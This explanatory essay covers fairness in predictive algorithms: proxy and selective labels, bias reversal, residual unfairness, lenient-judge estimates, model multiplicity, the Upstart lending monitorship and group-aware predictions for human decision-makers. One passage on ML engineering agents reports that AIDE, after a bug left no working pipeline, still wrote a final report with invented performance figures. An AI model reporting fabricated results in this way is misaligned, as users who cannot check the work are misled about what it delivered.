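In a heavily policed neighbourhood, a clean record is stronger evidence that someone is unlikely to offend, because most offenders there have already been arrested. Yet a model trained to predict arrests, with neighbourhood as a feature, gives people with clean records there higher scores than people with clean records elsewhere, even though they are less likely to offend. Leaving neighbourhood out makes the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting offending.

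The general condition concerns the true outcome Y, the recorded proxy Y′, a feature Z and the other features X. When the prediction is linear in Z, a developer should leave Z out if

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)\quad\text{and}\quad\operatorname{Cov}(Y',Z\mid X)$$

have opposite signs. In other words, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature goes with more of the proxy and less of the real thing. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise that is unrelated to the features, the usual advice holds and more information helps.

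Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data to test a model with fewer predictors. They kept future cost as the label but removed past costs and demographic variables, which reduced the number of predictors from 150 to 128. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more black patients, than the full model did.

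Criminal justice is harder because nobody has a record of true offending, so the researchers had to simulate it for 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. Leaving out the location of the arrest improved the forecast if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and criminal record, and made it worse if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A developer cannot tell from the arrest data alone which is true, so the decision to include a feature depends on a theory about how policing leads to arrests.

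The advice to predict accurately first and decide fairly afterwards needs qualifying when the data record only a proxy for the outcome that matters, because accuracy at predicting the proxy can be the wrong target. Estimates of what is lost by imposing fairness constraints can also be misleading. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used arrests as the outcome when they estimated how much violent crime such constraints would add. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that when arrest data exaggerate racial differences, some of the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint is only accuracy at predicting arrests. They are right that the estimated loss may be too high, but as they also note, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, so nobody can verify that the true loss is zero.

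### When the outcome is missing

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each, and 300 in each group would commit an offence if released. Judges release everyone in group A, and 300 offend. In group B, judges detain 400 people, 200 of whom would have offended. Of the 600 they release, 100 offend. The recorded misconduct rate is 30% for group A and 16.7% for group B, so the group that judges treated more harshly looks safer.

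A score that puts average risk at 30% for group A and 16.7% for group B matches the outcomes of released defendants in both groups. It fits group B as a whole badly, but an analyst who tests it on these records will not notice, because the evidence would have to come from the 400 people in jail.

Biased recording can have the opposite effect. Suppose judges release everyone and 300 people in each group offend, but the police detect 50% of the offences in group A and 70% in group B.

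| | Released | Offend | Recorded | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective labels, group A | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 30% |
| Selective labels, group B | 600 | 100 | 100 | 16.7% |
| Biased recording, group A | 1,000 | 300 | 150 | 15% |
| Biased recording, group B | 1,000 | 300 | 210 | 21% |

The true rate is 30% in every row. Harsh judges make group B look safer than group A, and vigilant police make it look more dangerous. If both are present, the recorded rates are 15% for group A and 11.7% for group B. With other numbers the order could change, so a developer can't work out which way a group's data are wrong just from knowing that the group has suffered discrimination.

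### Why biased decisions can produce favourable predictions

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a predictor trained on biased decisions may or may not reproduce the bias, depending on what the developer trains it to predict.

Their main example is police searches. Let Y = 1 if a pedestrian is carrying contraband, and let G = 1 if the pedestrian is black. An officer sees the recorded features X and other things U, such as nervous behaviour, that never enter the data. The officer searches when

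$$E[Y\mid X,U,G]\ge c-\tau G,$$

where c is the cost of a search and τ measures bias. If c is 0.3 and τ is 0.1, officers search white pedestrians who have at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband and black pedestrians who have at least a 20% chance.

Suppose a developer trains a predictor on pedestrians whom police officers searched. The more biased the officers were against black pedestrians, the more they searched those who were unlikely to be carrying anything, so a smaller share of their searches of black pedestrians succeeded. The predictor therefore gives black pedestrians lower risk scores when the officers were more biased. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It also occurs in hiring, where bias produces fewer records for the group instead of more. If a manager hires only exceptional black applicants, the black employees in the data perform unusually well, and a predictor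 trained on the manager's hires favours later black applicants.

Bias reversal requires three conditions, which the example of groups A and B can illustrate:

- **Selective labels.** If the records also showed what the 400 detained defendants would have done, group B's rate would be 30%.
- **A stricter standard for one group.** The judges in the example are harsher on group B, as if detaining its members had an extra benefit. Decision-makers who rely on stereotypes, or who judge one group less accurately than the other, may produce a different pattern.
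- **Information that the data lack.** If judges had picked the 400 at random, about 120 of them would have offended if released, and the rate among the other 600 would still be 30%. Recorded information can be harmless too. Suppose 400 people in each group have a prior conviction, half of whom would offend, and judges detain exactly those 400 in group B. A developer can learn the 50% risk from group A and apply it to both groups.

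The result depends on the label. Greater bias produces higher scores for black pedestrians if the developer trains the predictor to forecast the officer's decision to search, or counts everyone officers did not search as carrying nothing. Developers of hiring tools often use the human decision as the label, so their tools are likely to inherit its bias.

Rambachan and Roth checked these predictions with data from New York's "stop, question and frisk" programme for 2008 to 2013, which included more than 350,000 searches. They deleted some of the searches to create artificial datasets with different levels of bias. As bias against black pedestrians increased, fewer of them were in the top half of predicted risk of carrying contraband, but more were in the top half of predicted risk of being searched.

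The result assumes that the recorded outcome is correct, which is more plausible for contraband found in a search than for crime measured by arrests. It also holds reliably only if the predictor has access to group membership or can reconstruct it from other features. Otherwise, the gap between groups can move in either direction.

Low scores for later defendants also do not compensate the 200 people in group B who stayed in jail but would not have offended if released. Those scores are errors in the later defendants' favour, and a court that discovers the error may remove it.

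### Fairness corrections on a censored sample

Developers can adjust a predictor to satisfy a fairness criterion, but they usually do so using data from people whose outcomes they know. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that the adjusted predictor can still be unfair to the group that the original decisions disadvantaged.

Suppose two groups of loan applicants each include 100 people who would repay, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the past, the lender approved applicants with scores above 20 in group A and above 60 in group B. The records therefore contain 80 good borrowers from group A and 40 from group B. A developer who wants equal opportunity now chooses to approve 50% of the good borrowers in each group.

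In the records, a cut-off of 60 approves 40 of the 80 good borrowers in group A, and a cut-off of 80 approves 20 of the 40 in group B. Both rates are 50%, so the rule meets the test exactly. But among all applicants who would repay, the rule approves 40% of group A and 20% of group B. A cut-off of 60 for everyone would have approved 40% of each. The separate cut-offs created the inequality because the good borrowers on record from group B had unusually high scores.

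Kallus and Zhou conclude that bias persists because past lenders accepted weaker-looking applicants from one group than from the other, which they call "disparate benefit of the doubt". This is compatible with the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe, because the two results come from different uses of the same kind of data. Rambachan and Roth study a predictor whose scores are wrong because decision-makers knew something that the developer does not. In the lending example, the scores are accurate, but the developer sets the cut-offs on an unrepresentative sample. The people whom a harsh lender accepts look like good risks, which helps their group if a developer is estimating average risk but hurts it if a developer is deciding how much correction the group needs.

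If a lender has kept the applications it refused, the developer can give more weight to approved applicants who resemble those it refused. This method, called reweighting, requires that approval was unrelated to repayment among applicants with the same recorded features, and that the lender approved some applicants of each kind. In the example above, the lender approved nobody in group B with a score below 60, so the developer has nobody in that range to reweight.

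Kallus and Zhou applied the method to New York's stop-and-frisk data. They trained a model to predict whether a person had a weapon and adjusted it so that, among people who were stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they reweighted the data to represent the city's population, the rate was still 11% for non-Hispanic white people, but it was 14% for black people, 15% for black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

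These figures depend on the assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped and the people they did not stop were alike in every other feature, including the officers' reasons for suspicion. The researchers made this assumption because they had no data on people who were not stopped. It is hard to believe, so the case study is better evidence that a correction can fail outside its sample than of how badly it fails.

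### Using lenient judges to fill the gap

Sometimes researchers can estimate what the missing outcomes would have been. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, do this for bail in New York City. A rotating calendar assigns judges to court shifts there, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a strict or lenient judge more or less by chance.

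A judge who released everyone would reveal the true misconduct rate. No judge does, but comparing judges who release different shares of defendants can help estimate it. In group B, a judge who releases 60% of defendants sees a misconduct rate of 16.7% among those released. Suppose another judge, who sees similar defendants, releases 80% and sees a rate of 23.3%. A straight line through these two points reaches 30%, the true rate, at a release rate of 100%.

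Arnold and colleagues want to measure unwarranted disparity, meaning a difference in treatment between groups among people with the same true outcome or potential outcome. Here, the potential outcome is whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested if released. For each group g, let r be the share whom the algorithm recommends releasing, μ the share who would engage in misconduct, and ρ the share who would do so *and* whom the algorithm recommends releasing. The recommended release rates are then

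$$\frac{\rho_g}{\mu_g}\ \text{ for those who would},\qquad \frac{r_g-\rho_g}{1-\mu_g}\ \text{ for those who would not.}$$

The records give r for everyone, because the algorithm can score detained defendants too. The researchers estimate μ and ρ by extrapolating across judges, separately for black and white defendants.

"Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms" uses 595,186 bail cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges. It trains a model on data from released defendants, without race as an input, and sets the threshold so that the model recommends releasing 73% of defendants, the same share the judges released. An estimated 34.6% of all white defendants and 43.6% of all black defendants would commit pretrial misconduct if released. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the model recommended release for white defendants about 8 percentage points more often, on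 average, than for black defendants. This difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total racial gap in its recommendations.

Most of this disparity was among people who would engage in misconduct. The estimates imply that the model would release about 65% of white defendants in this group and 49% of black defendants. Among people who would not engage in misconduct, the gap was statistically distinguishable from zero only at low release rates. A test of equal opportunity that covered only this second group could have missed the disparity.

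The missing outcomes had little effect on this measurement. An estimate from released defendants alone was only 1.2 points lower. New York's judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, so fewer outcomes were missing than would be in a stricter court.

The result depends on several assumptions. The assignment of judges has to be as good as random, which the researchers support by showing that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. A defendant's potential for misconduct must not depend on which judge orders the release. The extrapolation also has to follow the right curve up to a release rate of 100%. Three different curves gave disparities of 7.9, 8.0 and 8.6 points, which is reassuring, though all three could be wrong in the range where there are few judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), which uses a similar extrapolation,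 adds that the outcome must be well measured among the people released. Rearrest may not meet that standard, and random assignment of judges can help estimate missing outcomes but can't correct for differences between arrests and offences.

Whether the 8 points show discrimination is also disputed. The groups' estimated base rates differ, so defenders of a single threshold would expect some disparity even from an accurate score and would not accept it as proof of discrimination. Arnold and colleagues define discrimination more broadly, to include disparities that arise from accurate statistical prediction.

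A later paper by the same researchers, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), traces the disparity to the model's features. In a linear model, each feature's contribution to the gap is its weight times the average difference in that feature between black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. If these black defendants average 0.5 more prior convictions than the white defendants, and each conviction adds 4 points to the score, prior convictions add 2 points to the gap. In New York, a conventional model gave black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher than it gave white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

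The researchers then subtracted these differences from the features and retrained the model, which removed the disparity. The new model also corrected for the missing outcomes, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. So selective labels can make a model considerably less accurate even where they hardly affect the measured disparity.

### Would better data be enough?

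One could argue that all these problems are failures of measurement, and that organisations should fix their data before anyone worries about the rest of the pipeline. The hospital case supports this, because the information needed for a better label was already in the patients' records and using it removed most of the disparity. Researchers can also sometimes find an independent measure of the truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate how much people speed, and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods for the same amount of speeding. Where a full set of true labels would cost too much, they suggest collecting them for a small sample and using it to decide which features to include.

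But more data of the same kind do not solve the problem of selective labels. If the court in the example processed a million defendants from group B in the same way, the misconduct rate among those released would still be 16.7%, only with a smaller margin of error. Observing the missing outcomes requires making different decisions. A lender can approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses. In a court, releasing defendants at random would risk other people's safety, and detaining them at random would mean jailing people for research. Estimates based on lenient judges avoid these harms, but they work only where cases are assigned to judges at random and some judges release nearly everyone.

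Some true outcomes can't reasonably be measured. Crimes that nobody reports leave no record, and a society might not want the surveillance it would take to find them. Decisions also affect who later has a record at all, so even a good dataset can become misleading.

Finally, even an organisation that could measure everything perfectly would have to choose what to measure. Avoidable costs and chronic conditions are both defensible labels for a care programme, but black patients would make up 21.0% of the highest-risk group if the hospital used avoidable costs and 26.7% if it used chronic conditions. To choose between them, the hospital has to decide whether the programme exists mainly to prevent emergencies or to look after the people with the most illness.

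## How the same data can yield different predictors

After an organisation has settled on its data and label, its developers decide which features to use, what kind of model to fit and how many versions of the predictor to try. These decisions can change the predictions for each group even when the data stay the same.

### When a group-blind prediction is more accurate

Gillis and colleagues show that under automation, the choice between a group-aware and a group-blind prediction involves a trade-off only if the true difference between the groups is large enough compared with the noise in the data. In that trade-off, the group-aware prediction is more accurate and the group-blind one has less disparity.

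Take people who have the same recorded features and differ only in group membership. A developer knows the outcomes of n such people, half from each group. The group-blind predictor gives everyone the average of all n outcomes, and the group-aware predictor gives each person the average for their own group. The loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. If Δ is the true gap between the groups' averages and σ is the standard deviation of outcomes within each group, the expected losses are

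$$\text{group-blind: }\ \frac{\Delta^2}{4}+\sigma^2\left(1+\frac1n\right),\qquad \text{group-aware: }\ \sigma^2\left(1+\frac2n\right).$$

Both losses contain σ² because individuals vary in ways that neither predictor can capture. The overall average lies halfway between the groups' averages, so the group-blind predictor misses each group's average by Δ/2, which adds Δ²/4 to the loss. The group-aware predictor avoids this error, but it estimates each average from half as many people, which doubles the sampling error from σ²/n to 2σ²/n.

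Suppose σ is 10 and n is 40.

| True gap | Loss, group-blind | Loss, group-aware | Disparity, group-blind | Average disparity, group-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 103.5 | 105 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 111.5 | 105 | 0 | 6 |

With a true gap of 2, the group-blind predictor is better on both accuracy and equal treatment. With a true gap of 6, the developer has to choose between them. The trade-off begins when the true gap Δ exceeds 2σ/√n, or about 3.2.

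That number is also the standard error of the gap that the developer would estimate from these 40 people, so using group membership improves the predictions only when the true gap is larger than the typical error in measuring it. When the true gap is 2, the wrong group would come out ahead in about one sample in four.

With 400 people instead of 40, the switch comes at 1, and a gap of 2 does create a trade-off. If, in a sample of 40, only 4 people belong to one of the groups, the switch comes at about 5.3. Separate estimates are therefore most likely to make predictions worse when a group is small. Pooling the groups is a form of regularization, which means keeping a model simpler than the data would allow so that it doesn't fit noise.

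A developer with data on only a few dozen students can't reliably estimate how grades and test scores relate to success in each group, which limits the argument for group-aware predictions in college admissions. This caveat matters much less for a lender with millions of records, and developers can also partially pool data across groups instead of fully combining or separating them. The caveat applies only to automated decisions, since a group-aware prediction can reduce disparity when a person with mistaken beliefs makes the decision.

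### Many models, similar accuracy

Developers can often find many models that fit the same data about equally well but make different predictions for the same individuals, and sometimes for whole groups. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and 50 in each group would repay. One model wrongly refuses 4 of the good borrowers in group A and 16 in group B. Another wrongly refuses 10 in each group. Neither makes any other mistakes, so both classify 180 of the 200 applicants correctly. But the first approves 46 people in group A and 34 in group B, while the second approves 40 in each. A lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer one model over the other.

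The second model is a less discriminatory alternative to the first. Under US disparate impact law, a lender can be liable for using a model if such an alternative would serve its business needs equally well. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and Kim (2024) argue that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists, and that developers should therefore have to look for one.

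How much room is there? Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out a limit. They measure a model's utility as the share of good borrowers it approves minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ is the relative cost of a bad loan. Let group 1 have the higher repayment rate. Write n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the groups, b₁ and b₂ for their repayment rates, and n₊ and n₋ for the total numbers of good and bad borrowers. An alternative with no disparity and at least the same utility exists whenever the current model's utility is no higher than

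$$U^*=1-\min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](b_1-b_2).$$

For example, suppose the two groups have 1,000 applicants each, with repayment rates of 60% and 40%, and λ is 1. A perfect predictor approves 600 people in the first group and 400 in the second, for a utility of 1. The lender could equalise approvals by refusing 200 good borrowers in the first group, which lowers utility to 0.8. A more typical model might approve 70% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones, for a utility of 0.5. That is far from the limit, so the model's owner can't claim that the disparity is mathematically unavoidable.

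However, the alternative in this example requires knowing exactly who will repay. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that a developer could learn such a model from the features on an application form.

### What a search can find

Laufer and colleagues retrained the same kind of model many times on each of two public datasets, using either random resamples of the training data or different random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that some training methods use. From up to 100 versions, they picked the one with the lowest disparity in selection rates on a separate evaluation set, then measured it on new test data. The table gives the results for the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It shows changes from the average version, in percentage points for disparity and hundredths for utility.

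| Model and search | Change in disparity | Change in utility | How often the pick really had the lowest disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampling | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |

The search reduced disparity for every model and also improved the random forest's utility, but most of the reductions in disparity were small. On the second dataset, German Credit, which is much smaller and had little disparity to begin with, none of the changes in disparity was significant.

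The last column matters for holding firms responsible, because even a developer who searches in good faith will often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Some legal scholars have suggested penalising firms that considered such a model and rejected it, but Laufer and colleagues think this would be a mistake.

They also prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. The problem resembles choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to an exact total, where getting close is much easier. Similarly, a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model that is nearly the least discriminatory. The difficulty of the search is therefore a weak excuse, at least if the law requires only significant improvements.

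Courts find it harder to judge an alternative that someone else proposes. Consider the rule "approve everyone in the lender's old data who repaid, and approve every applicant since then". It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, yet no lender could use it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that good measurements on existing data cannot be enough. They define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can *reasonably project* to be at least as accurate as the original and to have significantly less disparity. Comparing measured performance is usually enough for two models of the same type. But if a plaintiff offers a huge neural network in place of a lender's simple formula, the court also has to ask whether the network has merely memorised the data.

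It can also be hard to decide which data to use when comparing models. Suppose two models looked the same during development and the firm chose one arbitrarily. If a year of applications then shows that the other would have had less disparity, that is a good reason to switch models but a poor reason to blame the firm for its original choice. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that the straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model or much of its training data, so outsiders may be unable to make the comparison.

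### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, an American company, runs a lending platform whose model helps banks and investors approve and price consumer loans. The model uses applicants' education as well as their finances. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically black and Hispanic-serving colleges were paying more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its model. The firm and its statistical consultants had far more access than outsiders usually get, and they published their methods.

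They measured disparity with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. In the two-model loan example, the first model has a ratio of 34/46, or 0.74, and the second has a ratio of 1. The monitor looked for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90, as it did for black applicants compared with white applicants.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the search. The team tried many subsets of Upstart's existing variables and retuned the training settings. Most of the resulting models were too inaccurate or did not reduce the disparity, but two were of interest.

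| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error, on Upstart's own measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models raised the ratio for black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more with either model, because it collects a fee on each accepted loan, but its partners would have earned less. The profit estimates take the forecasts of Upstart's existing model as correct, which puts any model with different forecasts at a disadvantage.

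The monitor considered Model 2 acceptable but not Model 4. It reasoned that the measured error of Upstart's own model varied by about 10 points between test samples, so an alternative whose error fell within that range could be expected to perform as well. Upstart objected that an alternative should be compared directly with its model.

Upstart has a reasonable statistical point. Suppose a model has errors of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 on five samples, and an alternative's error is 3 points higher on each. The alternative's average error is well within the first model's range, even though the alternative did worse on every sample. Comparing the two models sample by sample would reveal this, but the monitor's method would not.

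But a consistent difference can still be too small to matter to a business, which was the monitor's main concern. It trained a baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five subsets. This suggests that small differences seen in development can disappear when conditions change. It is only one test, though, and the team had used later data to decide which variables to remove, so the alternative was built with some information from the test period.

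Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so it never switched to Model 2. By the time of Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the company had adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It rejected the monitor's standard for when an alternative is accurate enough, and the monitorship ended without agreement. Relman Colfax warned that if a firm insists on exactly equal accuracy, it will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and its testing may become "window-dressing".

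This is a problem for the claim that equally accurate alternatives almost always exist. In the monitor's experience, less discriminatory models often do somewhat worse on whatever measure the developers optimised. Laufer and colleagues' random forest improved on both counts, but they mostly used default settings, which probably left room for improvements that a commercial lender would already have made. For a well-tuned model, the practical question is how much accuracy a firm should have to give up, and multiplicity doesn't settle that.

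Upstart and the monitor also both trained their models on selective labels, from loans that Upstart had approved and borrowers had accepted.

### Finding the step that causes the disparity

Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, criticise the Upstart search as blind and exhaustive. They say it intervened only in the choice of features, which isn't quite right because the monitor also retuned the training settings. But the search did start without a hypothesis about the cause of the disparity. They would rather developers hypothesise which choice is responsible, change it, retrain and test again.

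Apparently minor technical choices can produce different predictors from the same data. If a program drops records that contain special characters, it may remove people with accents in their names. Filling in missing values in different ways can produce medical models with similar overall accuracy but different gaps between groups. A tax authority that predicts the amount of unpaid tax will select quite different people for audit from one that predicts whether the amount exceeds a threshold. Developers can use group membership to test for such effects, which in the United States carries less legal risk than using it to train the model.

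The researchers collected about 1,000 papers on fairness, mostly from 2018 to 2022, to see what help developers could get. Only about 300 dealt with a specific source of unfairness in the pipeline, and these concentrated on statistical modelling. Few examined whether to build a system at all, how to formulate the problem or what happens after deployment. Of the 300, 17% offered a way to measure whether a given choice would cause unfairness. The researchers found no technique for correcting biases that arise when people work with a model's predictions. They also found little on how fixes interact. One study did show that collecting more data to correct an unrepresentative sample can make a model less fair if the labels are biased.

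They also tested whether people with some training can trace a harm to its cause. The participants were 37 students in a graduate course on the ethics of machine learning, all of whom had taken at least one machine learning course. The students heard a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, with examples of what can go wrong at each stage. They then had 30 minutes to discuss a case in small teams and write down the prediction task, the harm, its likely causes and possible remedies.

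Many teams struggled with the exercise. One couldn't agree on whether its model was meant to predict who *should* receive an organ transplant or who *would*. Another blamed harm to black families in child welfare on software that recorded race only as white, black or other, though this could not plausibly have caused the harm. Several blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more, or recommended human oversight without considering what the humans would do. The exercise was short, involved a single class and had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence about professionals with weeks to investigate. But it suggests that telling people about the pipeline is not enough to make them good at diagnosing its problems.

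As a remedy, the researchers propose a "pipeline card", a list of questions for developers to answer at each stage. The questions include whether a label means the same thing in every group, how the program matches records when people have changed their names, and whether anyone will test the model together with the people who will use it. These are good questions, but in 2023 the cards were still under development, and the paper has no evidence that they lead to fairer systems.

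### Leaving the choices to software

Developers increasingly leave these choices to automated machine learning programs, which try many combinations of data preparation, model and settings and keep the one that scores best. In *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, Simões and Correia (2026) compared two versions of their program, one that scored only predictive performance and one in which fairness made up 20% of the score. Across three datasets, on income, credit card clients and bank marketing, the second version was on average 14.5% better on fairness and 9.4% worse on prediction, and it used 35.7% less data.

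The fairness score was an average of demographic parity, equalized odds and a measure of how differently the model performs across groups. When these conflict, the program determines which to sacrifice, because only their average counts. The researchers measured each gap between the combinations of protected characteristics with the highest and lowest values. In the credit card data, the smallest of these groups contains fewer than 15 of the 30,000 people, so part of any gap is probably noise.

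Newer tools, called machine learning engineering agents, use language models to write the whole pipeline from a description in ordinary English. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two of these agents, AIDE and MLZero, to build a classifier that detects malignant skin lesions. The agents had more than 17,000 training images labelled by skin tone. The researchers tested the resulting classifiers on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin, that a panel of dermatologists had also classified.

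Each agent received four versions of a request for a skin-lesion classifier and attempted each one seven times. The simplest version came from an imaginary dermatologist who just wanted a model. The second added "Be fair towards skin tone", the third specified which gap to minimise, and the fourth also suggested methods. Accuracy was how often a classifier scored a malignant lesion higher than a benign one, where 50% is chance. Every agent-built classifier was at least 10 points worse than the dermatologists, and the results varied a lot between runs. An expert-written pipeline produced a far fairer model than any of the agents did. It removed duplicate and poor-quality images, and weighed accuracy against the gap between skin tones when selecting the final model.

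The agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1, which newer models have far surpassed, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The agents' responses to each request are more informative. When the request only told AIDE to be fair, none of its seven pipelines read the skin-tone column. When the request named the gap to minimise, three of the seven monitored that gap and tried to reduce it. When it suggested methods, all seven did so, often by giving more weight to images of the rarer skin tones. This didn't make the classifiers fairer, because they were often close to guessing for the darkest skin, and reweighting the images did not fix that.

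A user could easily have missed such failures. Because of a bug in AIDE, some runs ended without a working pipeline, and the agent still wrote a final report with invented performance figures. Richter and colleagues found and patched the bug, but a dermatologist who can't program would have had only the report to rely on.

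## How a decision-maker's beliefs change the effect of a prediction

A recruiter who receives a prediction about an applicant usually has an opinion already. Gillis and colleagues model how the two combine. Their main finding is that a group-blind prediction, which creates no disparity when decisions are automated, can lead a person with mistaken beliefs to make more unequal decisions than a group-aware prediction would.

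### The model

Suppose a recruiter estimates how well applicants would do in a job, on a scale from 0 to 100. The applicants have the same recorded features except for their group. People like them average 51 in group A and 49 in group B, a true gap of 2. The recruiter correctly believes the overall average is 50 but thinks the groups average 54 and 46, a gap of 8.

A developer has the results of n past employees with these features, half from each group, and gives the recruiter one number. As under automation, the number is the average of either all n results (group-blind) or only those from the applicant's own group (group-aware). Either way, the recruiter can see which group the applicant belongs to and knows how the developer calculated the number.

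The recruiter then updates by Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence according to how precise each of them is. Write σ for the standard deviation of individual results within a group, and τ for the standard deviation of the recruiter's prior belief about each group's average. The evidence gets the weight

$$w=\frac{n\tau^2/2}{\sigma^2+n\tau^2/2}$$

and the prior belief gets the rest. Let β_g be the believed average of group g, β̄ the believed overall average, δ the believed gap, and f the prediction. The recruiter's estimates are

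$$\text{group-blind: }\ (1-w)\bar\beta+wf\pm\frac{\delta}{2},\qquad \text{group-aware: }\ (1-w)\beta_g+wf_g,$$

with a plus sign for group A and a minus sign for group B.

If σ is 10, τ is 5 and n is 40, then w is 5/6. The group-blind prediction averages 50, as the recruiter expected. An average of 50 is equally compatible with a gap of 0, 2 or 8, so the recruiter learns nothing about the gap and still estimates 54 for group A and 46 for group B. Group-aware predictions average 51 for group A and 49 for group B. They move the recruiter's estimates five-sixths of the way towards the truth, to 51.5 and 48.5, which reduces the estimated gap from 8 to 3.

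| | Disparity, group-blind | Disparity, group-aware | Loss, group-blind | Loss, group-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0 | 2 | 103.5 | 105 |
| Assistance | 8 | 3 | 110.7 | 103.7 |

The disparities are average differences in the estimates. The group-blind prediction does better on both counts under automation but worse on both under assistance.

Individual variation adds 100 to every loss. A recruiter with a group-blind prediction also misjudges each group's average by 3 points, which adds 9, and sampling noise adds 1.7. With a group-aware prediction, misjudging the averages adds only 0.25, but sampling noise adds 3.5.

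Without any prediction, the expected loss would be 109, slightly less than with the group-blind prediction. The recruiter already had the overall average right, so the group-blind prediction added only noise. Had the recruiter been 10 points off about the overall average, the group-blind prediction would have reduced the loss from 209 to 113.5. A decision-maker can therefore learn a great deal from group-blind predictions, but not about the difference between groups.

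### The two reversal theorems

The general results do not require beliefs to follow a normal distribution or the groups to be the same size. They do require that the decision-maker would still believe in a gap of at least δ after learning the overall average. If μ_A and μ_B are the groups' true averages and μ̄ is the overall one, this means

$$E[\mu_A-\mu_B\mid\bar\mu]\ \ge\ \delta>0,$$

where the expectation follows the decision-maker's own beliefs. The condition is there because an overall average can sometimes say something about the gap. A recruiter who was certain that group A averages 54, and then learned that the overall average was 52, would conclude that group B averages 50 and that the gap is only 4.

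Let Δ be the true gap, and let D be the disparity in the final decisions. The disparity reversal theorem says that if 0 ≤ Δ < δ, then with enough data on both groups it is almost certain that

$$D_{\text{aware}}<\delta\le D_{\text{blind}}.$$

Without any prediction, the disparity is also at least δ. Under automation the order is the opposite.

The trade-off reversal theorem covers accuracy as well as disparity. If 0 < Δ < δ and there is enough data, group-aware predictions reduce both disparity and expected loss under assistance. Under automation, they reduce the loss but increase the disparity. A regulator who bans group membership as an input, hoping to gain equality by giving up some accuracy, could therefore reduce both under assistance.

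Both theorems assume that the decision-maker can learn. Someone who is certain of a false gap will not change their mind however much data the developer collects. The theorems also cover only beliefs that exaggerate the gap. If the recruiter had believed there was no gap, the group-aware prediction would have raised the disparity from 0 to about 1.7.

In small samples, the exaggeration also has to be large enough for group-aware predictions to improve accuracy. In the example with normal beliefs, the condition is

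$$\delta-\Delta>\frac{2\tau\sigma}{\sqrt{n\tau^2+4\sigma^2}},$$

which is about 2.7 with the numbers above. A recruiter who believed in a gap of 4 instead of 8 would therefore produce a smaller disparity with the group-aware prediction, but slightly less accurate estimates.

### The experiment

To see how real people respond, Gillis and colleagues recruited 1,241 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. The participants guessed how well other people had done on a six-question maths test and earned more for accurate guesses. Each saw up to 12 of 24 profiles, which gave the test-taker's gender, age and education. Together they made 14,248 guesses.

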